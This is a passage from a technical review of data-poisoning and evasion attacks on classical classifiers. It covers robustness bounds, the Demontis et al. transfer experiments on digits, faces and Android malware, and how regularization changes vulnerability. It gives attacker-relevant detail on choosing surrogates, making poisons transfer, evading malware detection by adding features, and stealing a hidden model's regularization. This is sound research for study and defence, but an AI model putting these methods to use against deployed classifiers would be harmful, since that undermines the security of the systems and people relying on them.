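The influence function, a related tool from robust statistics, measures how fast a trained model changes when a tiny share of the data distribution moves to a single point. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) applies it to classifiers, including SVMs, kernel logistic regression and least squares, and gives conditions under which a point's influence is bounded.

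*Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), their later work on regression, gives an influence function that contains the inverse of a Hessian. The penalty adds 2λ to this Hessian in every direction, just as it enters the poisoning gradient. If the loss has a maximum slope, the total shift is at most proportional to 1/λ. With an RBF kernel, each point's influence is bounded under logistic loss but not under squared error. This difference matters less in classification, where an attacker can only submit labels of −1 or +1, not a target value of 1,000.

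The kernel also affects how far poisons can move the model. In a small simulation, the same paper takes 101 points scattered around a straight line and adds up to three points far out at x = 100 and y = 0. The number of added points strongly affects the fit with a linear kernel, while the fit with an RBF kernel stays stable. A linear learner needs a limited feature range to keep B small.

Whether more clean data lowers the limit depends on the form of the objective. With C fixed, 125 poisons have the same limit of CmB whether there are 500 clean images or 50,000. *Total stability of kernel methods* (Christmann, Xiang and Zhou, 2017) covers the other convention, in which λ stays fixed and multiplies a penalty added to the average loss. For hinge and logistic loss, the model then moves by at most κ/λ times the total variation distance between the clean and polluted data. That distance is at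 most the poisons' share of the training set, here 125 out of 625, or 0.2. With λ fixed, adding clean data reduces this share and therefore lowers the limit.

All of these results are upper bounds, which could be too pessimistic about weak regularization. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound for learning distributed over many machines, some of which hold poisoned data. It constructs losses and datasets for which the instability is at least proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the strength of the convexity. In the worst case, then, weaker regularization does make the model less stable. However, the construction is one-dimensional and artificial, so it is little evidence of how classifiers behave on digit or malware data.

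### Bounds on loss and on error

A limit on the weights still leaves open how much the victim's loss can rise. Steinhardt and colleagues bound that loss directly for a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. Suppose the attacker adds poisons equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, and they must lie in the region that the outlier filter permits. For any candidate weights θ, define

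$$U(\theta) = \text{average clean loss at } \theta \;+\; \varepsilon \times \text{worst loss of any permitted point at } \theta$$

No attack can push the training loss at θ above U(θ). The learner picks the weights with the lowest training loss, so its training loss after poisoning cannot exceed the minimum of U. Because losses are never negative, this minimum also bounds the loss on the clean points alone. Extending the bound to test loss requires assuming that training and test loss are close and that deleting outliers does not change the clean data much.

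They tried this on SVMs with a filter that knows the true class centers. On MNIST 1s and 7s and on dog and fish photographs, poisons equal to 30% of the clean data raised the test error to at most 4% in every attack they ran. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, where the filter constrains the attacker much less, poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. A filter that estimates the class centers from the polluted data is weaker, because the attack can shift the estimates. With 30% poisons, such an attack raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%.

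Regularization enters this theory through a limit ρ on the length of the weight vector, with a heavier penalty corresponding to a smaller ρ. The gap between training and test loss is at most proportional to ρ, so a smaller ρ makes the certified training loss a more reliable guide to test loss. But it also leaves the learner fewer weight vectors to choose from, so the certified loss, which is the minimum of U, can only stay the same or rise. At ρ = 0 all weights are zero, every point has a hinge loss of 1, and the certificate is 1 + ε, which is useless.

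Steinhardt and colleagues also ran a gradient attack like that of Biggio and colleagues against the first filter. It did much less damage than their own attack and seemed to get stuck in local minima, so low measured damage from a gradient attack is weak evidence of a low worst case. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) proposes global bounds on worst-case damage as certificates for regularized logistic regression and leaves tightening them to future research.

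Another line of theory bounds the error itself and measures complexity differently, by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the training data to make the learner fail on one test point, which the attacker knows and the learner does not. If some classifier in the class fits the clean distribution perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to η times the VC dimension.

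The guarantee is for targeted poisoning, but it also holds for availability attacks, because an attacker who must use one set of poisons for all test points can do no more harm than one who picks a new set for each point. The matching lower bound does not carry over, because the more constrained attacker may do less harm.

The result doesn't distinguish between the H and L models, even though it seems to imply that simpler victims are safer. A linear classifier on 784 pixels without an intercept has a VC dimension of 784 at any value of C, because its predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector and a penalty on squared length doesn't rule out any direction. The bound is also too large to be informative, since a poisoned fraction of one fifth times 784 is 157 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Finally, Hanneke and colleagues prove the optimal rate for a specially built learner,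 whose output need not belong to the original class, rather than for a regularized SVM.

### Why a small shift can still cause many errors

Bousquet and Elisseeff found that if the loss simply counts mistakes, a learner's uniform stability is either 0, in which case it always returns the same classifier, or 1. They therefore measured changes in the model's real-valued output, whose sign gives the prediction, instead of changes in its error.

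A prediction is safe if the output is further from zero than the poisons can move it. The output on a test point x changes by at most the shift in the weights times ‖x‖. For the linear SVM with C = 0.01, the bound allows one poison to change the output on an all-white image by 0.28 × 28 = 7.8, while the SVM's margin begins at an output of 1. The bound is therefore far too loose to guarantee predictions on digits.

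Regularization also shrinks the clean output, so a smaller movement can change its sign. In the earlier ridge example with one weight, the sign changed at the same poison position for every α.

With several features, the penalty can make the victim easier to break. Ridge regression gives the weights

$$w = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of X are the training points. As α grows, αI swamps XᵀX, and w approaches Xᵀy/α. The vector Xᵀy is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. A very strongly regularized ridge classifier therefore just compares each input with the difference between the two class sums. It no longer uses the information in XᵀX about which features vary a lot without helping to tell the classes apart.

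Consider an original example without an intercept: 100 clean points with two features, each limited to the range from −3 to 3. The first feature is 1 for positive points and −1 for negative ones. The second is 3 or −3 equally often in both classes, so it is pure noise. The attacker adds 12 copies of the point (3, 3) with label −1:

| Penalty | Clean weights | Weights after poisoning | Size of the shift | Clean points misclassified |
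|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | (1, 0) | (0.35, −0.07) | 0.66 | None |
| α = 100 | (0.50, 0) | (0.23, −0.05) | 0.28 | None |
| α = 1,000 | (0.09, 0) | (0.05, −0.02) | 0.04 | Half |

The victim with the heaviest penalty moves about a sixteenth as far as the unregularized one, yet it is the only one to make mistakes. Without a penalty, the second feature's weight stays low because the feature is noisy, and giving it more weight would worsen the fit to the clean points. This is the "resistance" that Koh and Liang saw in the inverse Hessian. A heavy penalty resists movement equally in all directions, so the poisons can tilt the weight vector toward the noisy feature.

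The number of poisons needed depends on how far apart the classes are, which varies widely across real datasets. In the limit of a very large α, nine copies of (3, 3) are enough to make the victim misclassify half of the clean points. If the first feature is 3 and −3 for the two classes instead of 1 and −1, the attacker needs 51.

SVMs and logistic regression approach the same class-sum classifier as C falls. When C is so small that every training point lies inside the SVM's margin, all coefficients equal C and the weights are C times the difference between the class sums. Then m poisons shift the weights by at most CmB, and dividing this bound by the length of the clean weight vector cancels C. Lowering C further therefore reduces the shift in the weights but does not change how vulnerable the predictions are.

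For 625 images of 784 pixels, this regime is guaranteed only when C is below about 0.000002. The strongly regularized digit SVM uses C = 0.01, so it may lie well outside the regime. At that setting, the penalty limits the shift, and the clean data may still have enough influence to keep the direction of the weights stable. Whether the victim makes fewer errors therefore depends on the data and the poisons.

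## Transfer experiments: how weakly and strongly regularized victims fared

A strong regularization penalty limits how far poisoning can move a victim's weights, but even a small shift can change many predictions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalty protects a real classifier.

In an early transfer test of availability poisons, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) trained logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier that minimizes squared error) and a small neural network on 100 examples of spam or ransomware data, then added up to 20 poisons. Poisons computed on one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other, though the attacker knew the victim's exact training set. Each learner had only one setting, so the test can't show whether regularization affects transfer.

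### Eight surrogates and thirteen victims

Demontis and colleagues varied both the learner and its regularization. Their main poisoning experiment used MNIST images of 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 500 images for training, 1,000 validation images for computing the attack and 1,000 for measuring the victim's error. They added up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the resulting training set, and also reported results at 5% and 10% (about 26 and 56 poisons).

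The surrogates were weakly regularized (H) and strongly regularized (L) versions of the linear SVM, the RBF SVM, logistic regression and the ridge classifier, with the values of C and α in the earlier table of settings. All eight also served as victims. The other five victims were:

- the H and L versions of the two-layer network;
- two random forests, which classify by a vote among 100 decision trees, one with no limit on the depth of its trees and one with a maximum depth of 6;
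- a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, whose design came from earlier research on evasion.

That gives 104 pairs of surrogate and victim at each level of poisoning. In some pairs, the surrogate and victim have the same learner and setting, so the attacker has guessed everything correctly except the training images.

They repeated the experiment on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of famous people from the internet. They kept the six people with the most photographs, and the classifier had to tell the most photographed person from the other five. The training, validation and test sets had 300 images each, so 20% poisoning meant 75 poisons. Some settings changed:

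| Learner | Digits, H and L | Faces, H and L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100 and 0.01 | the same |
| RBF SVM | C = 100 and 1, γ = 0.01 | C = 1,000 and 10, γ = 0.001 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 and 0.01 | C = 10 and 0.1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 10 and 100 | α = 1 and 100 |
| Two-layer network | weight decay 0 and 0.01 | weight decay 0 and 0.001 |

The face data contain 530 images of the first person and 758 of the others. A classifier that always predicted "someone else" would be wrong about 41% of the time, so a victim with an error above 40% has learned almost nothing useful. Even without an attack, the task is harder than digit classification, with a clean error of 13–17% for the learners in the table, compared with 3–5% on digits.

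### Average damage to each victim

The published tables give the error for every pair of surrogate and victim. Demontis and colleagues average these errors over victims, to rank the surrogates. Averaging them over the eight surrogates instead shows how each victim fared against a range of attackers. The next table does this for 20% poisoning, with errors in percent and the H version first:

| Victim | Digits, clean | Digits, poisoned | Faces, clean | Faces, poisoned |
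|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 4 / 4 | 30 / 13 | 14 / 17 | 40 / 28 |
| Logistic regression | 4 / 5 | 26 / 13 | 13 / 15 | 36 / 30 |
| Ridge classifier | 5 / 5 | 21 / 17 | 16 / 15 | 37 / 29 |
| RBF SVM | 3 / 3 | 13 / 5 | 14 / 14 | 33 / 26 |
| Two-layer network | 4 / 4 | 8 / 7 | 16 / 17 | 29 / 29 |

For the four learners other than the network, the strongly regularized version had the lower average error on both datasets. The difference was largest for the linear SVM. On digits, the poisons added 26 percentage points to the error of the weakly regularized SVM and 9 to that of the strongly regularized one. On faces, they added 26 and 11. Stronger regularization raised clean error by at most three points, for the linear SVM on faces.

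The pattern also holds for most individual surrogates. Four learners and eight surrogates give 32 comparisons on each dataset. On digits, the L victim had the lower error in 28 comparisons and the H victim in two, with two ties. On faces, the L victim had the lower error in 25 and the H victim in six, with one tie. In all eight cases where the H victim did better, the attacker had used a strongly regularized surrogate. Some of these differences were only one percentage point, but others were larger. On faces, for example, poisons computed on strongly regularized logistic regression gave the L version of the RBF SVM an error of 39% and the H version 35%. An attacker can thus cancel the L victim's advantage by using a surrogate with similar regularization.

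The H version of the RBF SVM has an average error of 13% on digits, largely because its error reached 42% under poisons from a surrogate with the same learner and setting. Without that surrogate, the two RBF SVMs would average 8% and 6%. The linear SVM's results depend less on any one surrogate, since its L version had lower error on digits than its H version under every surrogate.

The ridge classifiers differ least on digits, by under five points, and their settings are also closest there, with values of α only a factor of ten apart. On faces that factor is 100, and their average errors differ by eight points. For logistic regression, whereas the factor between the values of C was 1,000 on digits, it was only 100 on faces, and the difference in average error fell from 13 points to 6. An effect of the amount of regularization would explain both changes, but they are weak evidence for it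 because the images and the training-set size also changed.

Weight decay made almost no difference to the networks. On digits, few poisons from the simpler surrogates harmed the networks much, so weight decay had little damage to prevent. On faces, the poisons raised the error by 12 or 13 points both with and without weight decay, and the two versions ended up with about the same error. The weight decay of 0.001 on faces may have been too weak to matter. Demontis and colleagues did not compute poisons against the networks themselves, so these results cannot show whether weight decay would help against an attack designed for a network.

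### When the attacker knows the victim

Demontis and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the eight victims for which they could compute a poisoning gradient. They describe white-box attacks as a worst-case test that provides "empirical upper bounds" on the damage. The next table compares these errors with the highest error that any of the eight surrogates caused, again at 20% poisoning, in percent and with the H version first:

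| Victim | Digits, white-box | Digits, worst surrogate | Faces, white-box | Faces, worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 34 / 9 | 41 / 26 | 44 / 30 | 47 / 41 |
| Logistic regression | 31 / 28 | 37 / 26 | 44 / 43 | 45 / 42 |
| Ridge classifier | 32 / 32 | 34 / 31 | 44 / 39 | 47 / 42 |
| RBF SVM | 37 / 14 | 42 / 13 | 46 / 28 | 44 / 39 |

Regularization seems to help the two SVMs a great deal. For logistic regression on digits, it lowers the white-box error by only three points, and for the ridge classifier it doesn't lower the error at all. Demontis and colleagues state the finding without these exceptions in the slides for their 2019 talk: "High-complexity models are more vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning attacks."

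The statement fits logistic regression much better with fewer poisons. At 5% poisoning on digits, the white-box attack gave the H version an error of 24% and the L version 9%. At 10% the errors were 27% and 15%, and at 20% they were 31% and 28%. The strongly regularized victim needed about twice the share of poisons to reach roughly the same error, so in this case the penalty made the attack harder but did not prevent it. That is compatible with the C·m·B limit on how far the weights can move, which grows with every added poison. The ridge classifiers were already close at 5%, with errors of 15% and 12%.

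The average transfer errors show a different pattern. For logistic regression on digits, the difference between the H and L averages grew from 7 points at 5% poisoning to 13 points at 20%. Strongly regularized logistic regression and the two ridge classifiers, used as surrogates, raised the L version's error to between 20% and 26%, while the other five surrogates left it at 8% or less. Whether regularization appears to help therefore depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate, and a good choice comes close to the white-box result.

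### The SVM whose own attack was weak

White-box error understated how vulnerable the strongly regularized linear SVM was to poisoning. On digits, its white-box error was 9%, but poisons computed on strongly regularized logistic regression raised its error to 26%, almost three times as high. Poisons from the L and H versions of the ridge classifier raised it to 23% and 14%. On faces, its white-box error was 30%, and poisons from the logistic surrogate raised it to 41%, about the error of a classifier that always answers "someone else".

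The SVM was therefore more vulnerable than the white-box attack on it had shown. The same was true of other victims. Across the eight victims with a white-box result, transferred poisons did more damage than the white-box attack in 15 of 64 combinations on digits and 13 of 64 on faces, at 20% poisoning. The white-box errors reflect how well one search procedure worked, so they are not an upper limit on the damage.

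The poisons from the strongly regularized SVM also did little damage to the other victims. On digits, they raised no victim's error above 10%, even at 20% poisoning. Strongly regularized logistic regression had an error of 6% under them, compared with 28% under its own white-box attack. This suggests that the search had found poor poisons, because if the SVM had only been hard to damage, its poisons might still have badly hurt some of the weakly regularized victims.

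Demontis and colleagues explain such cases by saying that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better local maximum. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also gives this explanation, and it fits the logistic surrogate reasonably well. With the same C of 0.01, logistic regression is in effect a smoothed copy of the SVM. It replaces the sharp corner in the hinge loss with a curve, so every training point keeps some influence on the boundary.

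Another possible cause is the stall that occurs when a poisoning point's coefficient falls to zero. In that case, *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, Biggio and Demontis's published code for this attack, returns a zero gradient. The stall is less likely in a strongly regularized SVM, where the margin is wide and a mislabelled point must move far to leave it. It is therefore a better explanation for a weak attack on the H version than on the L version.

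Smoothness does not explain every case either. On faces at 5% poisoning, the white-box attack gave the weakly regularized linear SVM an error of 27%, while poisons computed on a surrogate with the same learner and the same C, but trained on other images, gave it an error of 39%. The surrogate was no smoother than the victim and the attacker knew less, so something else must have caused the difference, perhaps the starting images or the local maxima that the search reached. The smoothness explanation could be tested by starting the SVM's own search from the poisons found on the logistic surrogate and checking whether the search moves away from them, but the experiments did not include this test.

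Gradient alignment, R, also explains little of this variation. Demontis and colleagues found that its correlation with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error was statistically significant but only 0.31, both on digits at 10% poisoning and on faces at 20%.

With poisons from the most damaging surrogate, the strongly regularized (L) SVM on digits still had a lower error than the weakly regularized (H) version, 26% against 41%. But the gap was 15 points, compared with 25 under white-box attack, and on faces it shrank from 14 points to 6. With poisons from strongly regularized logistic regression on digits, the H version reached 28% error at 10% poisoning, while the L version reached 26% at 20% poisoning. Strong regularization roughly doubled the share of poisons required, as it did for logistic regression under white-box attack.

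Of the eight victims with a white-box result, the strongly regularized RBF SVM has the lowest worst-case error on digits, at 14% under the white-box attack and at most 13% under a transferred one. Seven of the eight surrogates left its error at 5% or less. The exception was another strongly regularized RBF SVM, whose poisons were generally weak. On faces, the logistic surrogate raised this victim's error to 39%, well above its white-box error of 28%. The victim may be harder to poison, but the digit result could also mean that none of the eight surrogates was a good basis for attacking it.

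Weakly regularized victims may also be more vulnerable than the gradient attacks suggest. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on linear classifiers that computes poisons without training the victim or using its gradient or parameters. The attacker picks one class, estimates where its images lie most densely, and places a mislabeled point there. Each poison is a weighted blend of a few real images, and the attacker adjusts the weights to move it into a denser region.

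They compared this simple attack with gradient attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression, with C at 1 and 100. One task was again to tell 9s from 8s, with 400 training images and five repetitions. The simple attack did about as much damage as the gradient attack on the SVM, and sometimes more when the victim was weakly regularized. This is surprising because in their two-dimensional example, the simple attack puts the poison far from the point that would maximize the validation loss. Both attacks did more harm at C = 100 than at C = 1, on digits and on color photographs from CIFAR-10. The direction of the regularization effect therefore does not seem to depend on the gradient search, though its size might, because the search can fall short by different amounts at the two values of C.

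### What the significance tests compared

Demontis and colleagues tested whether the difference between H and L victims could be due to chance. For each learner, they counted in how many of the ten repetitions the H version had the higher white-box error. If regularization made no difference, either version would be equally likely to do worse in each repetition. A two-sided binomial test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a count at least as lopsided as the one observed. The p-value is 0.002 for ten out of ten, 0.02 for nine, and 0.11 for eight.

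These are the p-values for victims at 5% poisoning:

| Learner | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | below 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RBF SVM | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Seven of the eight results are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The exception is logistic regression on faces, although its average error was still higher for the H version (37%) than for the L version (31%). With ten repetitions, two in the opposite direction can be enough to make a result non-significant, so this one doesn't show that regularization had no effect.

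The paper's general conclusion goes beyond its significance tests, which compare victims only under white-box attack at 5% poisoning. The p-values reported at 20% compare H and L surrogates, not victims. At 20% on digits, the two ridge victims had the same average white-box error, so the p-value of 0.02 at 5% poisoning does not apply there. The paper also does not test whether H and L victims differ under transferred poisons, which is what the owner of a hidden model would most want to know. The tables give average errors but no measure of variation across repetitions.

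The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On digits, the L version of the linear SVM had the lower error under all eight surrogates, in six cases by more than ten points. The eight comparisons are not independent, because they use the same pair of victim models and settings, but noise would still be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. A difference of one or two points in a single cell of the tables could be due to chance.

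The repetitions on faces are not fully independent either. Each used at least 900 of the 1,288 images, so any two shared at least 512 images, though perhaps in different roles. The binomial test treats the repetitions as independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The test also counts only the direction of each difference, so a victim that does better by half a point in all ten repetitions gets the same p-value as one that does better by 30 points.

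### Two settings do not make a curve

To choose C, an owner needs to know how the error under attack changes as C falls. Demontis and colleagues tested two regularization strengths per learner, and for the linear SVM the two values of C were 10,000-fold apart. As C falls from one to the other, the error might fall steadily, drop at some point and stay flat on either side, or reach a minimum and rise again. Any of these patterns could produce the same two measurements.

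The results also cannot be extended to penalties stronger than those tested. The L settings kept clean error close to that of the H settings, so they show the effect of a moderate penalty. In the earlier ridge example with two features, the victim withstood the poisons at α = 100 but misclassified half of the clean points at α = 1,000. An owner cannot determine from the 2019 tables how close a real classifier is to the point where the penalty itself causes such errors.

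The 2018 version of the study comes somewhat closer to a curve because it tests three settings for each SVM, with C at 0.01, 1 and 100 for the linear kernel and at 1, 10 and 100 for the RBF kernel. It also tests logistic regression as a victim, with C at 1 and 100. Demontis and colleagues averaged each victim's error over poisoning levels from 0% to 20%, and concluded that weakly regularized victims had larger poisoning gradients and suffered more damage. But this average cannot show whether the protection from strong regularization fades as the poisons accumulate, as it did for logistic regression under white-box attack in 2019.

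Cinà and colleagues also found that linear SVMs and logistic regression are already more robust at C = 1 than at C = 100. An owner who trains at C = 100 therefore has some reason to expect a benefit from lowering C to 1. The benefit of going from 1 to 0.01 is harder to judge, because much of the strongly regularized SVM's apparent robustness came from a weak attack.

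## Evasion and poisoning measured in the same study

Evasion is easier to measure than poisoning because the victim does not retrain and, if the victim is a linear classifier, the attacker's search can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. Demontis and colleagues used the same gradient search on test inputs for evasion and on training examples for poisoning. Both sets of experiments compare high-complexity (H) and low-complexity (L) models using the same three metrics: gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability.

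### The evasion experiments

The digit classifiers again had to distinguish 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, the victim was trained on 5,900 images and the surrogate on another 5,900, and 1,000 were used for testing. The attacker could change a test image by a Euclidean distance of up to 5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each.

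The second dataset, DREBIN, contains about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app has some property, such as a certain permission or a suspicious web address. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million features, trained on 30,000 apps and attacked 1,000 malicious ones. The budget is an ℓ1 distance, which for yes-or-no features is the number of changes. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any, because removing code might break the malware. The error is the share of malware that the victim accepts as legitimate when its threshold allows false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps.

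The surrogates were H and L versions of the linear SVM, the RBF SVM, logistic regression, the ridge classifier and a two-layer network. All ten also served as victims, along with two random forests.

### Strongly regularized victims resist both attacks

The next table gives each victim's error in percent, with the H version first. The transfer columns show the published errors averaged over the ten surrogates, each trained on the full surrogate dataset.

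| Victim | Digits, budget 1, white-box | Digits, budget 1, transfer | Malware, 10 features, white-box | Malware, 10 features, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 18 / 9 | 100 / 56 | 71 / 23 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 16 / 14 | 97 / 90 | 58 / 44 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 / 83 | 14 / 12 | 100 / 92 | 25 / 18 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 73 / 34 | 22 / 15 |
| Two-layer network | 31 / 21 | 8 / 9 | 83 / 65 | 41 / 30 |

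Under white-box attack, the L version of every learner did better on both datasets, and the linear SVM again showed the largest difference. This agrees with the poisoning experiments, although weight decay helped the network more against evasion, reducing its error there while making almost no difference to the damage from transferred poisons.

As with poisoning, stronger regularization made evasion harder but did not prevent it. In one example, an image needed a change of 0.45 to fool the weakly regularized linear SVM and 1.7 to fool the strongly regularized one. At a budget of 5 on digits, white-box evasion still caused 100% error in every victim the attacker could attack directly.

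Transfer narrowed the gap between the two linear SVMs on digits from 77 points to 9, mostly because transferred attacks had so little effect on the weakly regularized SVM. Its gradient had an average alignment of only 0.24 with those of the surrogates, compared with 0.61 for the strongly regularized SVM. Even a surrogate with the same learner and the same C, but trained on other images, reached an alignment of only 0.14 with the weakly regularized SVM. Stronger regularization therefore made the victim's gradient smaller, which limits the damage, but also made its direction easier to guess. With these data the first effect was larger, so the strongly regularized SVM still suffered less damage.

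The malware results were an exception. When the attacker trained surrogates on a fifth of the data and added 30 features, the strongly regularized ridge victim missed 28% of the malware on average, and the weakly regularized one missed 23%.

### The best surrogates differ

For evasion, the strongly regularized surrogates transferred better. For poisoning, the result depended on the learner. These are the average errors that each surrogate caused across all victims, in percent and with the H version first:

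| Surrogate | Evasion, digits, budget 2 | Evasion, malware, 10 features | Poisoning, digits, 20% | Poisoning, faces, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22 / 69 | 24 / 34 | 11 / 6 | 25 / 26 |
| Logistic regression | 31 / 51 | 31 / 35 | 13 / 17 | 35 / 38 |
| Ridge classifier | 21 / 43 | 18 / 28 | 15 / 17 | 34 / 34 |
| RBF SVM | 57 / 68 | 24 / 34 | 13 / 10 | 29 / 28 |
| Two-layer network | 56 / 66 | 35 / 35 | not run | not run |

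The contrast between evasion and poisoning is clearest for the linear SVM. Its strongly regularized version, with C = 0.01 in both experiments, was the best surrogate for evading digit classifiers and the worst for poisoning them.

On digits at a budget of 2, the strongly regularized (L) surrogate did more damage than the weakly regularized (H) surrogate of the same learner to all twelve victims. Against a weakly regularized linear SVM, attacks built on a surrogate with the same C caused an error of 27%, while those built on a strongly regularized one caused 80%. Demontis and colleagues explain that strongly regularized models learn smoother and more stable functions, which approximate other models better. The pattern is less uniform on malware. With ten added features, the weakly regularized linear SVM missed 83% of the malware altered using a weakly regularized linear SVM as the surrogate,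 and 65% of the malware altered using a strongly regularized one.

The evasion surrogates also needed little data. Strongly regularized linear SVMs trained on 1,180 digits caused an average error of 64% at a budget of 2, compared with 69% when trained on all 5,900. The weakly regularized SVM was a better surrogate with less data, causing an error of 41% with 1,180 digits and 22% with 5,900. This may be because a fixed C regularizes more strongly when there are fewer training points, but the same reasoning applies to the ridge classifiers, which became slightly worse surrogates with less data.

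For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues recommend a surrogate with about the same level of regularization as the victim. The published errors allow a direct check of this advice, using the eight victims that also served as surrogates. Four surrogate learners and eight victims give 32 comparisons between an H and an L surrogate on each dataset, at 20% poisoning:

| Victims | Digits: matching surrogate did more damage | Faces: matching surrogate did more damage |
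|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularized | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Strongly regularized | 13 of 16, with 3 ties | 16 of 16 |

The advice therefore works well for strongly regularized victims. On digits, all six exceptions occurred when strongly regularized logistic or ridge surrogates attacked weakly regularized linear victims. The three exceptions on faces involved the same kinds of surrogate and victim, with differences of one or two points.

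These exceptions matter to an attacker who does not know the victim's regularization. On digits, strongly regularized logistic regression and the strongly regularized ridge classifier tied as the surrogates that caused the highest average error, 17%. Poisons from the logistic surrogate raised the average error of the six linear victims to 32% but left the other seven victims at 4%, about their clean error. Those seven include the weakly regularized RBF SVM, whose error rose sharply when the poisons came from a matching surrogate. Demontis and colleagues suggest that networks and random forests have enough capacity to fit these unusual training points without changing how they classify other images.

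On faces, the differences in average damage between H and L surrogates were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets. Averaging is another likely cause, because it can hide a surrogate's better results against half of the victims if its results against the other half are worse. For example, the weakly regularized linear SVM surrogate raised the error of the weakly regularized linear SVM victim to 47% and that of the strongly regularized one to 19%. The strongly regularized surrogate raised the same victims' errors to 23% and 30%, yet the two surrogates' averages across all victims were 25% and 26%.

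In their 2018 draft, Demontis and colleagues had already concluded that the best poisoning surrogates match the victim's regularization. They argued that large changes in C move the local maxima of the poisoning problem to very different regions of the feature space. But they had computed poisons only on SVMs, including linear ones with C at 0.01, 1 and 100. They did not add the logistic and ridge surrogates until 2019, so the exceptions could not have appeared in the draft.

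"Strongly regularized" also means different things in the two kinds of experiment. The ridge classifier with α = 10 is the L version for evasion on digits and the H version for poisoning. Logistic regression has C = 1 in its L version for evasion and C = 10 in its H version for poisoning. Because the evasion models trained on almost twelve times as many images, these two logistic models have nearly the same penalty relative to the average loss per image. The evasion results therefore provide little evidence about logistic surrogates as strongly regularized as the one that did so well at poisoning.

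### How well alignment and variability predict transfer

If the linear approximation holds, alignment equals the share of the white-box damage that transfers. Demontis and colleagues tested this by comparing alignment with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error for each pair of surrogate and victim. They also compared it with the similarity of the two attacks, measured as the correlation between the changes that each made to the same starting point. These are the Pearson correlations with alignment:

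| Attack and data | Similarity of the changes | Ratio of transfer to white-box error |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Evasion, malware | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, faces | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The squared correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship would account for. In the last column, this share is 83% for evasion on digits, 48% for evasion on malware and about 10% for poisoning on either dataset. Alignment is therefore a good guide for choosing between evasion surrogates but a weak one for choosing between poisoning surrogates.

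Part of the weakness comes from the ratio itself, because both errors include mistakes that the victim makes without any attack. Under evasion at a budget of 1, the weakly regularized linear SVM has a clean error of 3% and a white-box error of 96%, so a transferred attack with no effect has a ratio of 0.03. Under 10% poisoning, the strongly regularized linear SVM has a clean error of 4% and a white-box error of 7%, so poisons with no effect have a ratio of 0.57. A weak white-box search also makes the denominator too small, which can push the ratio above 1 for reasons unrelated to alignment.

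Alignment at the starting point may also be a poor predictor of where a long search ends. *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a later study of evasion, supports this explanation. It examines a technique that randomly resizes an image during the attack, which makes the attack transfer better from some surrogates and worse from others. Across eight pairs of image networks, alignment on the unaltered image never predicted whether resizing would change the outcome for that image. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps was weakly associated with the outcome on all eight pairs, with an average correlation of 0.22. Poisoning searches typically take about a hundred steps and retrain the model at each one, so the starting gradient could be even less informative there.

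Within each learner, the H versions had higher loss variability, V, and their evasion attacks transferred less well. In the poisoning experiments on digits, this pattern reversed for SVMs, and the H versions, with their more variable losses, were the better surrogates.

Demontis and colleagues explain that the poisoning loss is fairly stable for most classifiers, so reducing its variability further helps the attacker little. On digits, V ranged from roughly 0.00001 to 0.001 for evasion and only up to about 0.0001 for poisoning. This comparison is rough because the two losses have different scales. But a stable poisoning loss is plausible, because it combines the losses on 1,000 validation images, so the quirks of any one training set should partly cancel out. An evasion attacker uses the loss on only one image.

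They conclude that alignment matters more than variability for poisoning. That may be true, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the differences between surrogates unexplained.

### Estimating the victim's regularization

To follow the advice about matching, an attacker has to know how strongly the victim is regularized. Demontis and colleagues suggest estimating this with a method from Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*. The method starts from the same fact as the poisoning gradient: at the end of training, the gradient of the training objective is zero. If b is the gradient of the total training loss and a is the gradient of the penalty without its constant, then

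$$b + \lambda a = 0, \qquad \hat\lambda = -\frac{a^\top b}{a^\top a}$$

The first formula gives one equation per weight, but λ is the only unknown, so the second uses least squares to find the λ that best fits all the equations.

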